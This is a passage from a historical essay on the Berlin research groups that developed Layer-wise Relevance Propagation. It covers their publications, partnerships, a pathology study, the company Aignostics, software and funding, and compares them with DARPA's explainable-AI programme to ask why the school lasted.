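Journals published 37 of the 77 papers, a high share for machine learning, where researchers mostly publish at conferences. Only three papers appeared at the field's three leading conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, and none of those were at NeurIPS.

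The Berlin groups chose the entries, however, and their choices affect the count. The joint website omits *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, a 2019 NeurIPS paper that Müller co-wrote, although the documentation for Zennit, one of the groups' software packages, cites it. The paper showed that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its heatmap almost arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction. The only paper under the website's heading for network pruning (removing the parts of a network that matter least) is about preventing networks from forgetting earlier tasks. Fraunhofer HHI's fuller list, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, includes *Pruning by Explaining*, a 2021 article in *Pattern Recognition* that would have fitted the heading better.

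The website is also out of date. At least four of the eight papers it lists as preprints have since appeared in journals, including the paper on Concept Relevance Propagation. Counting these four as journal papers would raise the journal total to 41, so the preference for journals is not just a result of the outdated list.

Judging by the venues, the groups wrote mainly for engineers who work with images and signals and for researchers in medicine and biology. Eight of the ten papers in applied journals are in medicine, neuroscience or biology, and seven of the ten date from 2022 or later. HHI's background in video and communications probably explains part of the engineering share. The venues show whom the authors wanted to reach, but not who read the papers.

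### From joint papers to parallel ones

The two Berlin groups worked together closely. Müller and Samek are both authors of 38 of the 77 papers on the same list. Samek is an author of another 20 without Müller, and Müller of 17 without Samek. Montavon and Maximilian Alber each wrote one of the remaining two alone.

Müller and Samek co-authored 28 of the 33 papers up to 2019, but only 10 of the 44 from 2020 on. HHI increasingly published on concepts and on repairing flawed models, while Müller's group worked on similarity models, graph networks and transformers. Montavon still linked the two groups. In 2024 he wrote two papers with Samek and Lapuschkin but without Müller.

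### Partners and what they contributed

Klauschen, the pathologist among the LRP paper's six authors, co-wrote seven papers on the list, more than anyone else from outside machine learning. In this partnership, pathologists select and label the tissue images, and the machine learning researchers train the networks and compute the heatmaps.

Matteo Valleriani of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, also in Berlin, co-authored three papers with Müller and Montavon. The historians had large collections of old documents and knew which similarities between them were meaningful, while Müller's group had the models. One of the papers, *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP, which the Berlin groups later also used on chest X-rays.

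Fabian Horst and Wolfgang Schöllhorn, who study human movement, contributed recordings of people walking. They wrote two of the listed papers with Samek and Lapuschkin. The four and Müller also released a public data set of such recordings in 2018, according to Samek's web page.

Partnerships with other machine learning groups produced fewer papers:

- **Linz:** Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, wrote a 2019 book chapter on explaining LSTMs with three colleagues from Linz and four researchers from Berlin. His group contributed its knowledge of the architecture, and the Berlin researchers contributed LRP.
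- **Google:** Google researchers helped to develop PatternAttribution. Five of that paper's seven authors later also worked on the iNNvestigate software, so the link led to a tool as well as a method.
- **Tel Aviv:** Lior Wolf is the last author of the 2022 study on conservation in transformers, his only paper on the list. He continued to work on LRP without the Berlin groups and is also an author of *Revisiting LRP*.

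Müller's second post, at Korea University, and his Korean grant gave him time and money, but they are not evidence that a separate group in Seoul worked on LRP.

The Berlin groups' longest partnerships were with people who had data they wanted to understand. These partners could supply new material for years, whereas a joint project on one type of network ended once it had produced the propagation rules for that type.

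### An applied study: finding tumour cells

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues tested whether LRP could help pathologists check a cancer classifier. The team came mainly from TU Berlin, HHI and the Charité, and included Klauschen, Müller, Samek, Lapuschkin and Binder.

The researchers used images of stained tissue from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, for three types of cancer. A pathologist marked areas of tumour and other tissue, which the researchers cut into patches of 200 by 200 pixels. For each cancer, they took GoogLeNet, a network already trained on ordinary photographs, and trained it further to tell tumour patches from the rest. They kept a fifth of the cases for testing.

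| Cancer | Cases | Patches | Share with tumour | F1 score | Cells and structures labelled for the cell test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin (melanoma) | 38 | 26,746 | 71.6% | 0.87 | 3,961 |
| Breast | 72 | 2,748 | 84.0% | 0.95 | 1,803 |
| Lung | 39 | 13,165 | 36.5% | 0.90 | 2,722 |

The F1 score in the table is an average over both classes, weighted by their size, and 1 would be perfect.

To make the heatmaps, the researchers used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the top layer and the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional layers. With these settings, the alpha-beta rule cannot create negative relevance, so any evidence against cancer in a heatmap comes from negative contributions in the top layer.

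### Did the heatmaps find the cells?

The networks had learned from labels for whole areas, so the researchers could use individual cells as an independent test. A pathologist labelled the cells in five larger images for each cancer, leaving out ambiguous ones. The researchers gave each cell the average relevance of a small circle around it and set negative relevance to zero. They then used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well this number separated cancer cells from everything else. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer cell has more relevance than a randomly chosen other structure, with ties counting as half.

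Random heatmaps had an AUC of 0.5, as expected, and the LRP heatmaps were clearly better for all three cancers. The result was weakest for skin, which the researchers traced to two of the five images. These contained immune cells that had moved into the tumour, and the network gave these non-cancer cells slight positive relevance. Without the two images, the AUC for skin rose to 0.94. The F1 score did not reveal this problem because it only measures whether the network labels whole patches correctly.

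A low value on this test could mean that the network relies on the wrong cells or that LRP misrepresents a good network. The test also assumes that a good network would use every cancer cell in a patch, although a few might be enough to recognise a tumour. Hägele and colleagues pointed out that pathologists also judge how cells are arranged, which a heatmap cannot show clearly.

### Three faults in the training data

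The researchers then examined three ways in which training data can mislead a network.

In the first experiment, they used 2,116 breast tissue images from an earlier study, each labelled only for the cell in the centre. A network trained on these images learned to focus on the centre and sometimes missed tumour cells elsewhere. It still did well on test images labelled the same way, but the heatmaps revealed the bias. Training on randomly placed crops reduced it. The AUC improved by 5%, which they describe only as a trend in the paper's abstract.

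In the second experiment, the researchers introduced an artificial fault by putting a single-colour square, 5 by 5 pixels, in the top left corner of every cancer patch. The square covered one pixel in 1,600 and was hardly visible in some patches. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images, but the heatmaps showed that it was relying on the square.

For the third, they left all images of necrosis, or dead tissue, out of the training data for skin cancer, as someone preparing a data set might do because dead tissue seems irrelevant to the task. The resulting network misclassified large parts of the dead tissue as cancer. The average relevance was positive in half of the necrotic regions they checked. A network trained on the complete data distinguished dead tissue from cancer.

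In a separate test, they raised the share of cancer patches in each training batch from 50% to 80%. The network then found more of the cancer but also raised more false alarms, and its heatmaps became almost entirely positive. A developer could use this to adapt a classifier to its purpose, such as finding tiny metastases in many lymph nodes, where missing one is worse than a false alarm.

These experiments are more convincing than a few attractive heatmaps because in each case the researchers knew the fault and had a better network for comparison. But knowing the fault also made it easier to recognise, and the study did not test whether a pathologist who had not been told about the square or the missing tissue would have noticed anything. The study is also not evidence that LRP is better than competing methods. Hägele and colleagues expected other methods to work as well if their heatmaps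 were equally detailed, and objected mainly to coarser heatmaps such as Grad-CAM's.

### Aignostics

Klauschen and Müller also helped turn this line of research into a company, Aignostics, which analyses tissue images for hospitals and drug makers. The Berlin Institute of Health's *Aignostics raises €5m Seed Round to advance AI-powered pathology* (2020) dates the formal start of Aignostics to early 2018, when researchers from the Charité and TU Berlin joined the institute's support programme for digital health projects. Another page from the institute gives 2020 as the founding year and names Klauschen, Viktor Matyas and Maximilian Alber as founders, "in cooperation with" Müller. The two dates are compatible if the project began in 2018 and became a separate company in 2020. The funding announcement traces the groundwork to the pathology patent first filed in 2011.

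Alber, the iNNvestigate paper's first author, went from the Berlin school into industry, becoming the company's chief technology officer.

Aignostics had twelve employees in April 2020, according to the Berlin Institute of Health's *Precise diagnostics with AI* (2020). Pathologists from several university hospitals had marked thousands of images to train its software, and the Charité's pathology institute already used it in diagnostics. According to Müller, the software's heatmaps let pathologists judge whether a classification is plausible. The founders also hoped to discover new biomarkers by training a network on tissue from patients who had or had not responded to a therapy. A heatmap might then show a visible feature that predicts the response.

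In August 2020, the company raised 5 million euros from investors led by drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim's venture fund. It later grew to more than 100 employees. Its "Explainable AI" platform drew on research from Fraunhofer, the Charité and TU Berlin, but neither of the 2020 announcements mentions LRP or a licence for its patents. The announcements are good evidence that explanation helped to sell medical software, but weaker evidence that the product used LRP.

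The company now also markets products for other benefits. In September 2026, it opened early access to PathoSearch, which Aignostics (2026) describes as a visual search engine for pathology cases. A month later, it launched HETA Clinical, a product family for which Aignostics (2026) promises faster pathology work and fewer failed molecular tests.

### Free software

According to the joint website, LRP "can be easily implemented in most programming languages". This is true of the basic backward pass, but good heatmaps usually need a mix of rules. Ready-made software therefore mattered for a method intended to reach doctors and engineers.

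The Berlin groups published four main software papers:

- **LRP Toolbox (2016):** This package contains implementations for Python and Matlab and one for Caffe, the software behind the photograph experiments of 2015. Hägele and colleagues used the Caffe version for their tissue images.
- **iNNvestigate (2019):** This library for Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, offers LRP, gradient methods, PatternAttribution and others through the same few commands. A user can compare several methods on one network without programming each of them.
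- **Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy (2021):** These three programs work in sequence. Zennit computes explanations for networks built in PyTorch, and lets the user assign a rule to each type of layer. CoRelAy clusters the explanations for a whole data set, as in Spectral Relevance Analysis. ViRelAy displays the clusters in a web browser so that a person can look for suspicious ones.
- **Quantus (2023):** This toolkit, developed with Marina Höhne's group, evaluates explanations instead of producing them. It brings together many published tests, including pixel flipping and the randomisation of a network's weights.

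The Berlin groups rewrote LRP for Caffe, Keras and PyTorch as each became popular with other researchers. They rewrote it again for transformers with LXT.

For years, LRP's inventors had judged it with their own tests. Quantus is a shared collection that lets outsiders run the same tests on any explanation method, although the results still depend on which test they choose.

### Tutorials, workshops and books

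The Berlin groups gave their first conference tutorial at ICASSP, a signal processing conference, in New Orleans on 5 March 2017. It had the same title as the later review by Montavon, Samek and Müller, *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*. Samek's web page lists nine conference tutorials on explanation from 2017 to 2021. After ICASSP, the groups taught LRP to other likely users at conferences on pattern recognition, computer vision, medical imaging, image processing and biomedical engineering. They gave their first tutorial at a machine learning conference in 2020, at ECML-PKDD, and another at ICML in 2021.

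They also addressed people with no technical background. They demonstrated LRP at the CeBIT trade fair in Hanover in 2017 and 2018 and at Berlin's Long Night of the Sciences in June 2017. Visitors to the joint website can draw a digit and watch the heatmap appear.

Two workshops at major machine learning conferences led to books. Samek co-organised "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?", held at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Long Beach on 9 December 2017. Springer's 439-page book *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2019) took most of its title from the workshop. Samek, Montavon and Müller edited it with Andrea Vedaldi and Lars Kai Hansen. Vedaldi had co-written the 2013 work on image gradients that the LRP paper treated as a rival approach.

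The second workshop, at ICML in July 2020, was about explaining models other than deep classifiers. Müller and Samek edited the corresponding book, *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* (2022), with four researchers from elsewhere, including Andreas Holzinger.

By editing the books, the Berlin groups influenced how newcomers learned about explanation. Six of the publication list's 11 book chapters are in the 2019 volume, including an overview of LRP and a guide to programming it. Readers of that volume learned about LRP alongside competing methods, but from a book that LRP's inventors edited.

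### Standards

HHI had long helped to set video standards, and Samek's department applied this experience to machine learning. The department contributed to a group on machine learning in future networks, including 5G, at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications. HHI worked there on data formats and machine learning technologies. Samek, Müller and Thomas Wiegand also wrote an invited introduction to explainable AI for the first issue of the *ITU Journal* in 2018.

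Samek also belongs to the expert group for a standard on compressing neural networks, developed by MPEG, the body behind common video formats. Neither activity made LRP a standard. They dealt with communication networks and compact models, and explanation was at most a related interest. HHI researchers have used relevance to decide which parts of a network to remove or store with less precision, but the compression standard does not require this.

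In 2021 and 2022, HHI published two white papers called *Towards Auditable AI Systems* with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the association of the country's technical inspection companies. The papers brought work on explanation closer to regulation, because these organisations could eventually help decide how companies must test AI systems, though white papers are not binding.

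### Use outside Berlin and prizes

Other researchers examined LRP within a few years of its publication. *Evaluating layer-wise relevance propagation explainability maps for artificial neural networks* (2018), a conference paper in the repository of CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, investigated and proposed to refine claims that LRP heatmaps correlate significantly with image features that people can interpret. The paper's motivation was that scientists might use the heatmaps to decide whether to trust a model and to learn from their data.

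The method has also become known far from image recognition. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists articles on algorithmic trading (2021) and supply chains (2025) among the works that cite Bach and colleagues. Many authors cite the paper only as one of several explanation methods, so these citations show that people know the paper but don't show that they have used LRP. Software is better evidence of practical interest. Captum, Meta's explanation library for PyTorch, includes its own version of LRP, so users can apply the method without any code from Berlin.

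Many other applications involved the Berlin groups themselves. Samek was an author of studies that used explanation methods in research on air pollution, dental images and the ageing brain. These studies show that the Berlin groups could find partners in many fields, not that outside researchers adopted LRP independently.

Samek's prizes include best paper awards from *Pattern Recognition* (2020), *Digital Signal Processing* (2022), the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2025) and *Information Fusion* (2025). He was also named a Highly Cited Researcher in 2025. The journals that gave him awards are in the engineering fields where the Berlin groups published most often. The 2022 award was probably for the review based on the first tutorial, which is the only *Digital Signal Processing* article on HHI's explainability list. Samek also works on image quality and network compression, so some of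 the other awards may have been for work unrelated to explanation.

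## Why did the school last?

Eleven years after the LRP paper, most of the people who wrote it still lead research in Berlin. Historians of science have worked out what a research school needs to last, and the Berlin groups meet those criteria fairly well, though they met them better in 2015.

### Is "school" the right word?

Scientists often used the word "school" as an insult. In *Research Schools and Their Histories*, Servos (1993) quotes nineteenth-century chemists who accused rival schools of clinging to a pet theory. Servos also quotes August Kekulé, who advised others to free themselves "from the spirit of the school". As late as 1972, the sociologist Diana Crane wrote that members of a school accept their leader's ideas uncritically, reject outside judgement and may start a journal to avoid hostile referees.

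The Berlin groups are not a school by Crane's standard. Müller co-wrote the PatternAttribution paper, which argues that LRP explains even linear models incorrectly, and the groups publish mostly in journals they do not run.

Historians now use the term "school" more kindly. Gerald Geison's 1981 definition, which Servos calls canonical, requires a small group of mature scientists to pursue "a reasonably coherent programme of research" alongside advanced students in the same institutional setting, in direct and continuous contact.

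The Berlin groups fit part of this description. They had a shared programme, and students worked on it from the start. But Müller was the only senior machine learning researcher among the founders. Montavon and Samek had only just finished their doctorates, so the early group looked more like one professor with recent students than a group of mature scientists. The "same institutional setting" fits less well, because the founders worked at a university, a Fraunhofer institute and a hospital. It helped that all three were in one city and that people held posts at two of them at once.

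Size is now a problem too, because Müller's group has more than 50 researchers, who cannot all be in continuous contact with each other, let alone with everyone at HHI. The programme has also spread beyond explainability. When Samek became a professor in 2022, he told BIFOLD that he wanted to develop explainability, the compression of neural networks and federated learning, which trains one model on many devices without collecting their data in one place.

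In retrospect, Fraunhofer HHI divides this history more neatly into three phases: explaining single predictions (2012–2018), understanding the model (2018–2023) and "holistic understanding" since then. The first phase begins three years before LRP. Much of the work on clustering and transformers came out during the second phase, although it explains single outputs, the focus of the first.

Servos reports that most historians who use Geison's category have to stretch or qualify it, but doesn't think this invalidates the category. "School" describes the Berlin research well up to about 2019, but "two related groups with a common origin" would be more exact for the years since.

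### What a school needs

Geison's definition of a school doesn't cover what makes one last. In *The Chemist Breeders*, Morrell (1972) tried to explain this by comparing two early nineteenth-century chemistry laboratories, Justus Liebig's in Giessen and Thomas Thomson's in Glasgow. He began with what he called a conjectural model of the ideal school.

Morrell's ideal school has a director whose research programme is too large for one person and whose reputation grows with it. Müller fits this description. By 2015 he had held his chair for nine years, and the programme soon needed theory, tests, software and medical partners. Morrell also noticed that such programmes often grow out of a director's early frustrations. In Berlin, the frustration came from classifiers for tissue images that gave only a score. Morrell's model fits less well after 2014, when Samek started directing his own group.

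A school also needs a regular supply of students, and Morrell thought university teachers were better placed to find them than scientists elsewhere. TU Berlin supplied students and awarded the doctorates that Fraunhofer cannot. According to Morrell, the most ambitious students hoped to found their own schools, modelled on their master's. Samek and Montavon both later led groups, but in the same city as their former professor.

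According to Morrell, a school does best with "relatively simple, fast, and reliable" methods that ordinary students as well as brilliant ones can apply to important problems in a new field. He called the result a knowledge factory. Liebig's students, for example, had an improved way of analysing organic compounds. The Berlin students had a backward pass that takes about as long as computing a gradient, and pixel flipping, which needs no human participants. A doctoral candidate could complete a publishable project by choosing a new type of model, deriving a rule for it, checking whether relevance was conserved and comparing the heatmaps with those of other methods.

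The comparison with chemistry is weakest on reliability. A second chemist could repeat an analysis and check whether the numbers agreed, but there is usually no known correct heatmap for a photograph, and different tests can rank the methods differently.

Morrell's remaining conditions matter less here or are harder to check:

- **Publication.** Ideally the director controls a journal. Müller and Samek had no journal but edited two books, and anyone in machine learning can release a preprint. Access to print is no longer the obstacle it was in 1830.
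- **Charisma.** Morrell judged this by how keen students were to be known as a director's pupils. Montavon thanked Müller warmly in his thesis, but doctoral candidates usually thank their supervisors.
- **Institutional support.** A director who paid for the laboratory out of fees and salary could lose money by attracting more students. Müller's chair and BIFOLD's budget protect him from this. HHI is more exposed, since Fraunhofer institutes must earn most of their research budget.

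### What the American programme bought

For comparison, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had a well-funded programme on the same subject, called Explainable Artificial Intelligence. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and started the research in May 2017, 22 months after the LRP paper came out. Fraunhofer HHI gives 2015 as the launch date, which makes the programme look as old as LRP.

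*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a program with two phases, the first lasting 18 months and the second 30. Eleven teams developed explanation methods and interfaces for them, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. One of the eleven, led by the company Charles River Analytics, included two universities and a second company and had a four-year contract worth almost 8 million dollars.

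DARPA spent 11.1 million dollars on the programme in the 2017 fiscal year, according to its February 2018 budget document. DARPA (2019) lists 17.4 million for 2018, 18.8 million for 2019 and a request for 26.1 million for 2020. The four figures total about 73 million, excluding the programme's final year. The true total for those four years may be lower, because the 2020 figure is only a request, and DARPA had originally requested 22 million for 2019, more than the 18.8 million later listed.

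DARPA's explanation programme ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the software toolkit that came out of it. Assured Autonomy, which DARPA described as an outgrowth of the programme, had a budget from 2018, so the two ran alongside each other. Its purpose was to provide safety guarantees for machines such as self-driving vehicles. The universities and companies on the explanation programme's twelve teams remained, and some may have continued working on explanation with other grants. DARPA had funded a portfolio of projects with a fixed end date and never aimed to create a permanent group.

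Gunning and Aha insist that researchers must judge an explanation by how well it helps people. Their plan for DARPA's teams compared users who received full, partial or no explanations, plus a control group with an ordinary system, and measured satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. Such studies are closer to what explanations are for than pixel flipping is, but they are slower because each needs a working interface, a realistic task and participants. By Morrell's reasoning, pixel flipping was better suited to a steady output of student papers, whatever its merits as a test.

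### Methods that need no new rules

Three other well-known explanation methods appeared soon after LRP: LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) from the University of Washington, and Grad-CAM from Georgia Tech. LIME changes an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the prediction over every order in which the features could be added. Computing these values exactly for 20 features means considering 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, so SHAP usually approximates them.

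In their general form, LIME and SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so someone who moves from an image network to a transformer can keep using them. LRP needs a propagation rule for every operation in the new network, and the Berlin groups spent years writing such rules. Needing new rules is a disadvantage for users, but it helps a research group because each new kind of network brings new thesis topics.

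This comparison covers methods, but a school consists of people. A proper test would trace the later posts, grants and students of the people who developed LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM in the same detail as those of the Berlin founders. If they scattered while the use of their methods kept growing, a method can keep spreading without a school. If one of the teams stayed together without permanent funding or an applied institute nearby, neither can be essential to a school's survival.

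### Money and law came late

Temporary grants supported the school for its first seven years. BIFOLD's permanent funding began only in 2022, after the Berlin groups had done most of the work that made them known. That funding can help explain why the school still exists in 2026, but it was probably not the main reason the school lasted.

In 2020 the American agency DARPA requested more for research on explanation alone than BIFOLD now receives in a year for 14 groups, yet DARPA's programme still closed on schedule. This should not be counted as a failure, but it also suggests that a large budget is not enough to keep researchers together if the funding has an end date.

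The founders also helped bring about the permanent funding. In the Bernstein Network's *The Berlin Institute for Foundations of Learning and Data BIFOLD* (2020), Müller recalled that in talks with the research ministry he had always presented the Bernstein centres, a computational neuroscience network that began in 2004, as a model for the new AI centres. This is his own account, and it does not establish that his argument decided the matter. Still, the funding was partly a result of the groups' success, so it is hard to treat as an independent cause.

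European transparency rules are the weakest explanation. PLOS ONE received the LRP manuscript in 2014, before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018 and before its AI Act of 2024. Fraunhofer HHI now cites both laws as signs of how far explanation has come, and the German research minister used transparency as an argument for BIFOLD in 2020, so the political climate probably helped with later funding. But such funding did not require a European law. DARPA paid for the same kind of research because military commanders and operators had to trust the systems they used.

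In the 2020 interview, the Bernstein Network asked Müller whether there was a distinctly European approach to transparency. He gave mainly an engineering reason for transparency, saying that developers need to see when a model is right for the wrong reasons so they can improve it.

### An open definition, and people with data

The school may have lasted mainly because its founders defined LRP by a few constraints and left the rest open. That would explain the long series of variants under the same name, some of them by outsiders. Most came from Berlin, but Lior Wolf continued the work in Tel Aviv without the Berlin groups. In 2022 Samek was still planning, with Müller and Montavon, to extend the groups' explanation methods further into regression, segmentation and clustering.

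An open definition can also allow a research programme to continue after it has stopped producing new knowledge. Servos mentions the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a programme progressive if it produced new predictions and degenerating if it did not. Spectral Relevance Analysis passes this test, because it led the researchers to the aeroplane fault they had missed. A rule that only restores conservation in the latest network is a smaller achievement. Servos warns that such judgements are hard to make with confidence, and for LRP they differ from paper to paper.

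The open definition is a better explanation for why the method lasted than for why Berlin remained its centre, since anybody could have written the new rules.

Demand from medicine and science is a similarly limited explanation. It was there from the beginning, in the work on tissue images, and it gave the groups new material. HHI describes a network that recognised Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Researchers used Concept Relevance Propagation to compare what the network had learned with the brain regions that doctors already associate with the disease. But if such demand had sustained the school, applied papers should have been common throughout, and most of the applied-journal papers on the groups' publication list are recent. Hospitals elsewhere also wanted to understand their software, and this demand helped the Berlin groups because they were already established and had methods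 to offer.

### Founders who stayed, and two employers

If the school lasted because its founders stayed in Berlin, the work should have moved with any founder who left. Binder's departure is the only test of this. He kept publishing with his former colleagues after he left, while most of the activity remained in Berlin. One departure proves little, but it suggests that a founder cannot move a school without posts and students.

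The others had good reasons to stay, since Samek, Montavon and Lapuschkin all rose to leading posts in Berlin. They got these jobs at least partly because the research succeeded, so their staying was both a result and a cause of the school's growth.

The combination of a university chair and an applied institute is a stronger explanation. It gave students two places to work and the groups two sources of income. In the BIFOLD interview, Samek counted 12 patent registrations from his collaborations with researchers at TU Berlin, though some came from his work on compression. The partnership does not seem to have been indispensable, since output rose, judging by the groups' publication list, when the two sides began to write fewer papers together. It seems to have mattered most while the HHI group was small, before each side could support itself.

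The school also needed a technique that students could keep extending, which LRP provided. Müller had run a chair and a Fraunhofer group side by side before, and members of those groups produced the explanation vectors, but no school formed around that method.

The founders, the two employers and the open definition were all in place by 2015, early enough that they could help explain why the school lasted. Most plausibly, the definition left problems to solve, the two institutions provided people to work on them, and the founders stayed and kept the results connected. Temporary grants paid for this work, and permanent funding made it more secure.

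### The sceptical view

LRP may have lasted because its inventors kept writing about it, with only modest use elsewhere. Researchers who have secure jobs and doctoral students go on publishing, usually about what they know best. Meta included LRP in its Captum library, which shows some outside interest but not how often people use the method.

Müller said in 2020 that "many people use our tools", and HHI writes that LRP is still in use worldwide. Both may well be right, but their statements do not settle the question, because neither gives a number and both had an interest in claiming wide use.

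Müller also said that explainable AI emerged in Germany, "especially in Berlin", but other accounts leave Berlin out. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, credits DARPA with first formalising the field in 2017. In their outline of the promising research behind DARPA's three strategies, Gunning and Aha mention deconvolution and the 2016 system of Ribeiro and colleagues, the inventors of LIME, but not LRP. Neither the Berlin version nor the DARPA version is a good history of the field, which already had methods in 2007 and 2008.

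The sceptical view is more convincing about LRP's adoption than about the research. Persistence alone would not have produced the horse and aeroplane findings, from which people can learn something about widely used data even if they never run LRP.

Listing whatever was present at the time is also a risky way to explain a success. Other groups with a chair, a neighbouring institute and loyal founders may have tried to build schools and failed, but nobody writes their history. Servos makes the related point that the same factor can help a school in one setting and harm it in another. In Berlin, most of the possible causes were present together for years and reinforced each other, so this case alone cannot show which ones the school needed. A clearer test will come when Müller gives up his chair, because the school's founder will then be separated from the university post for the first time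 since LRP began.
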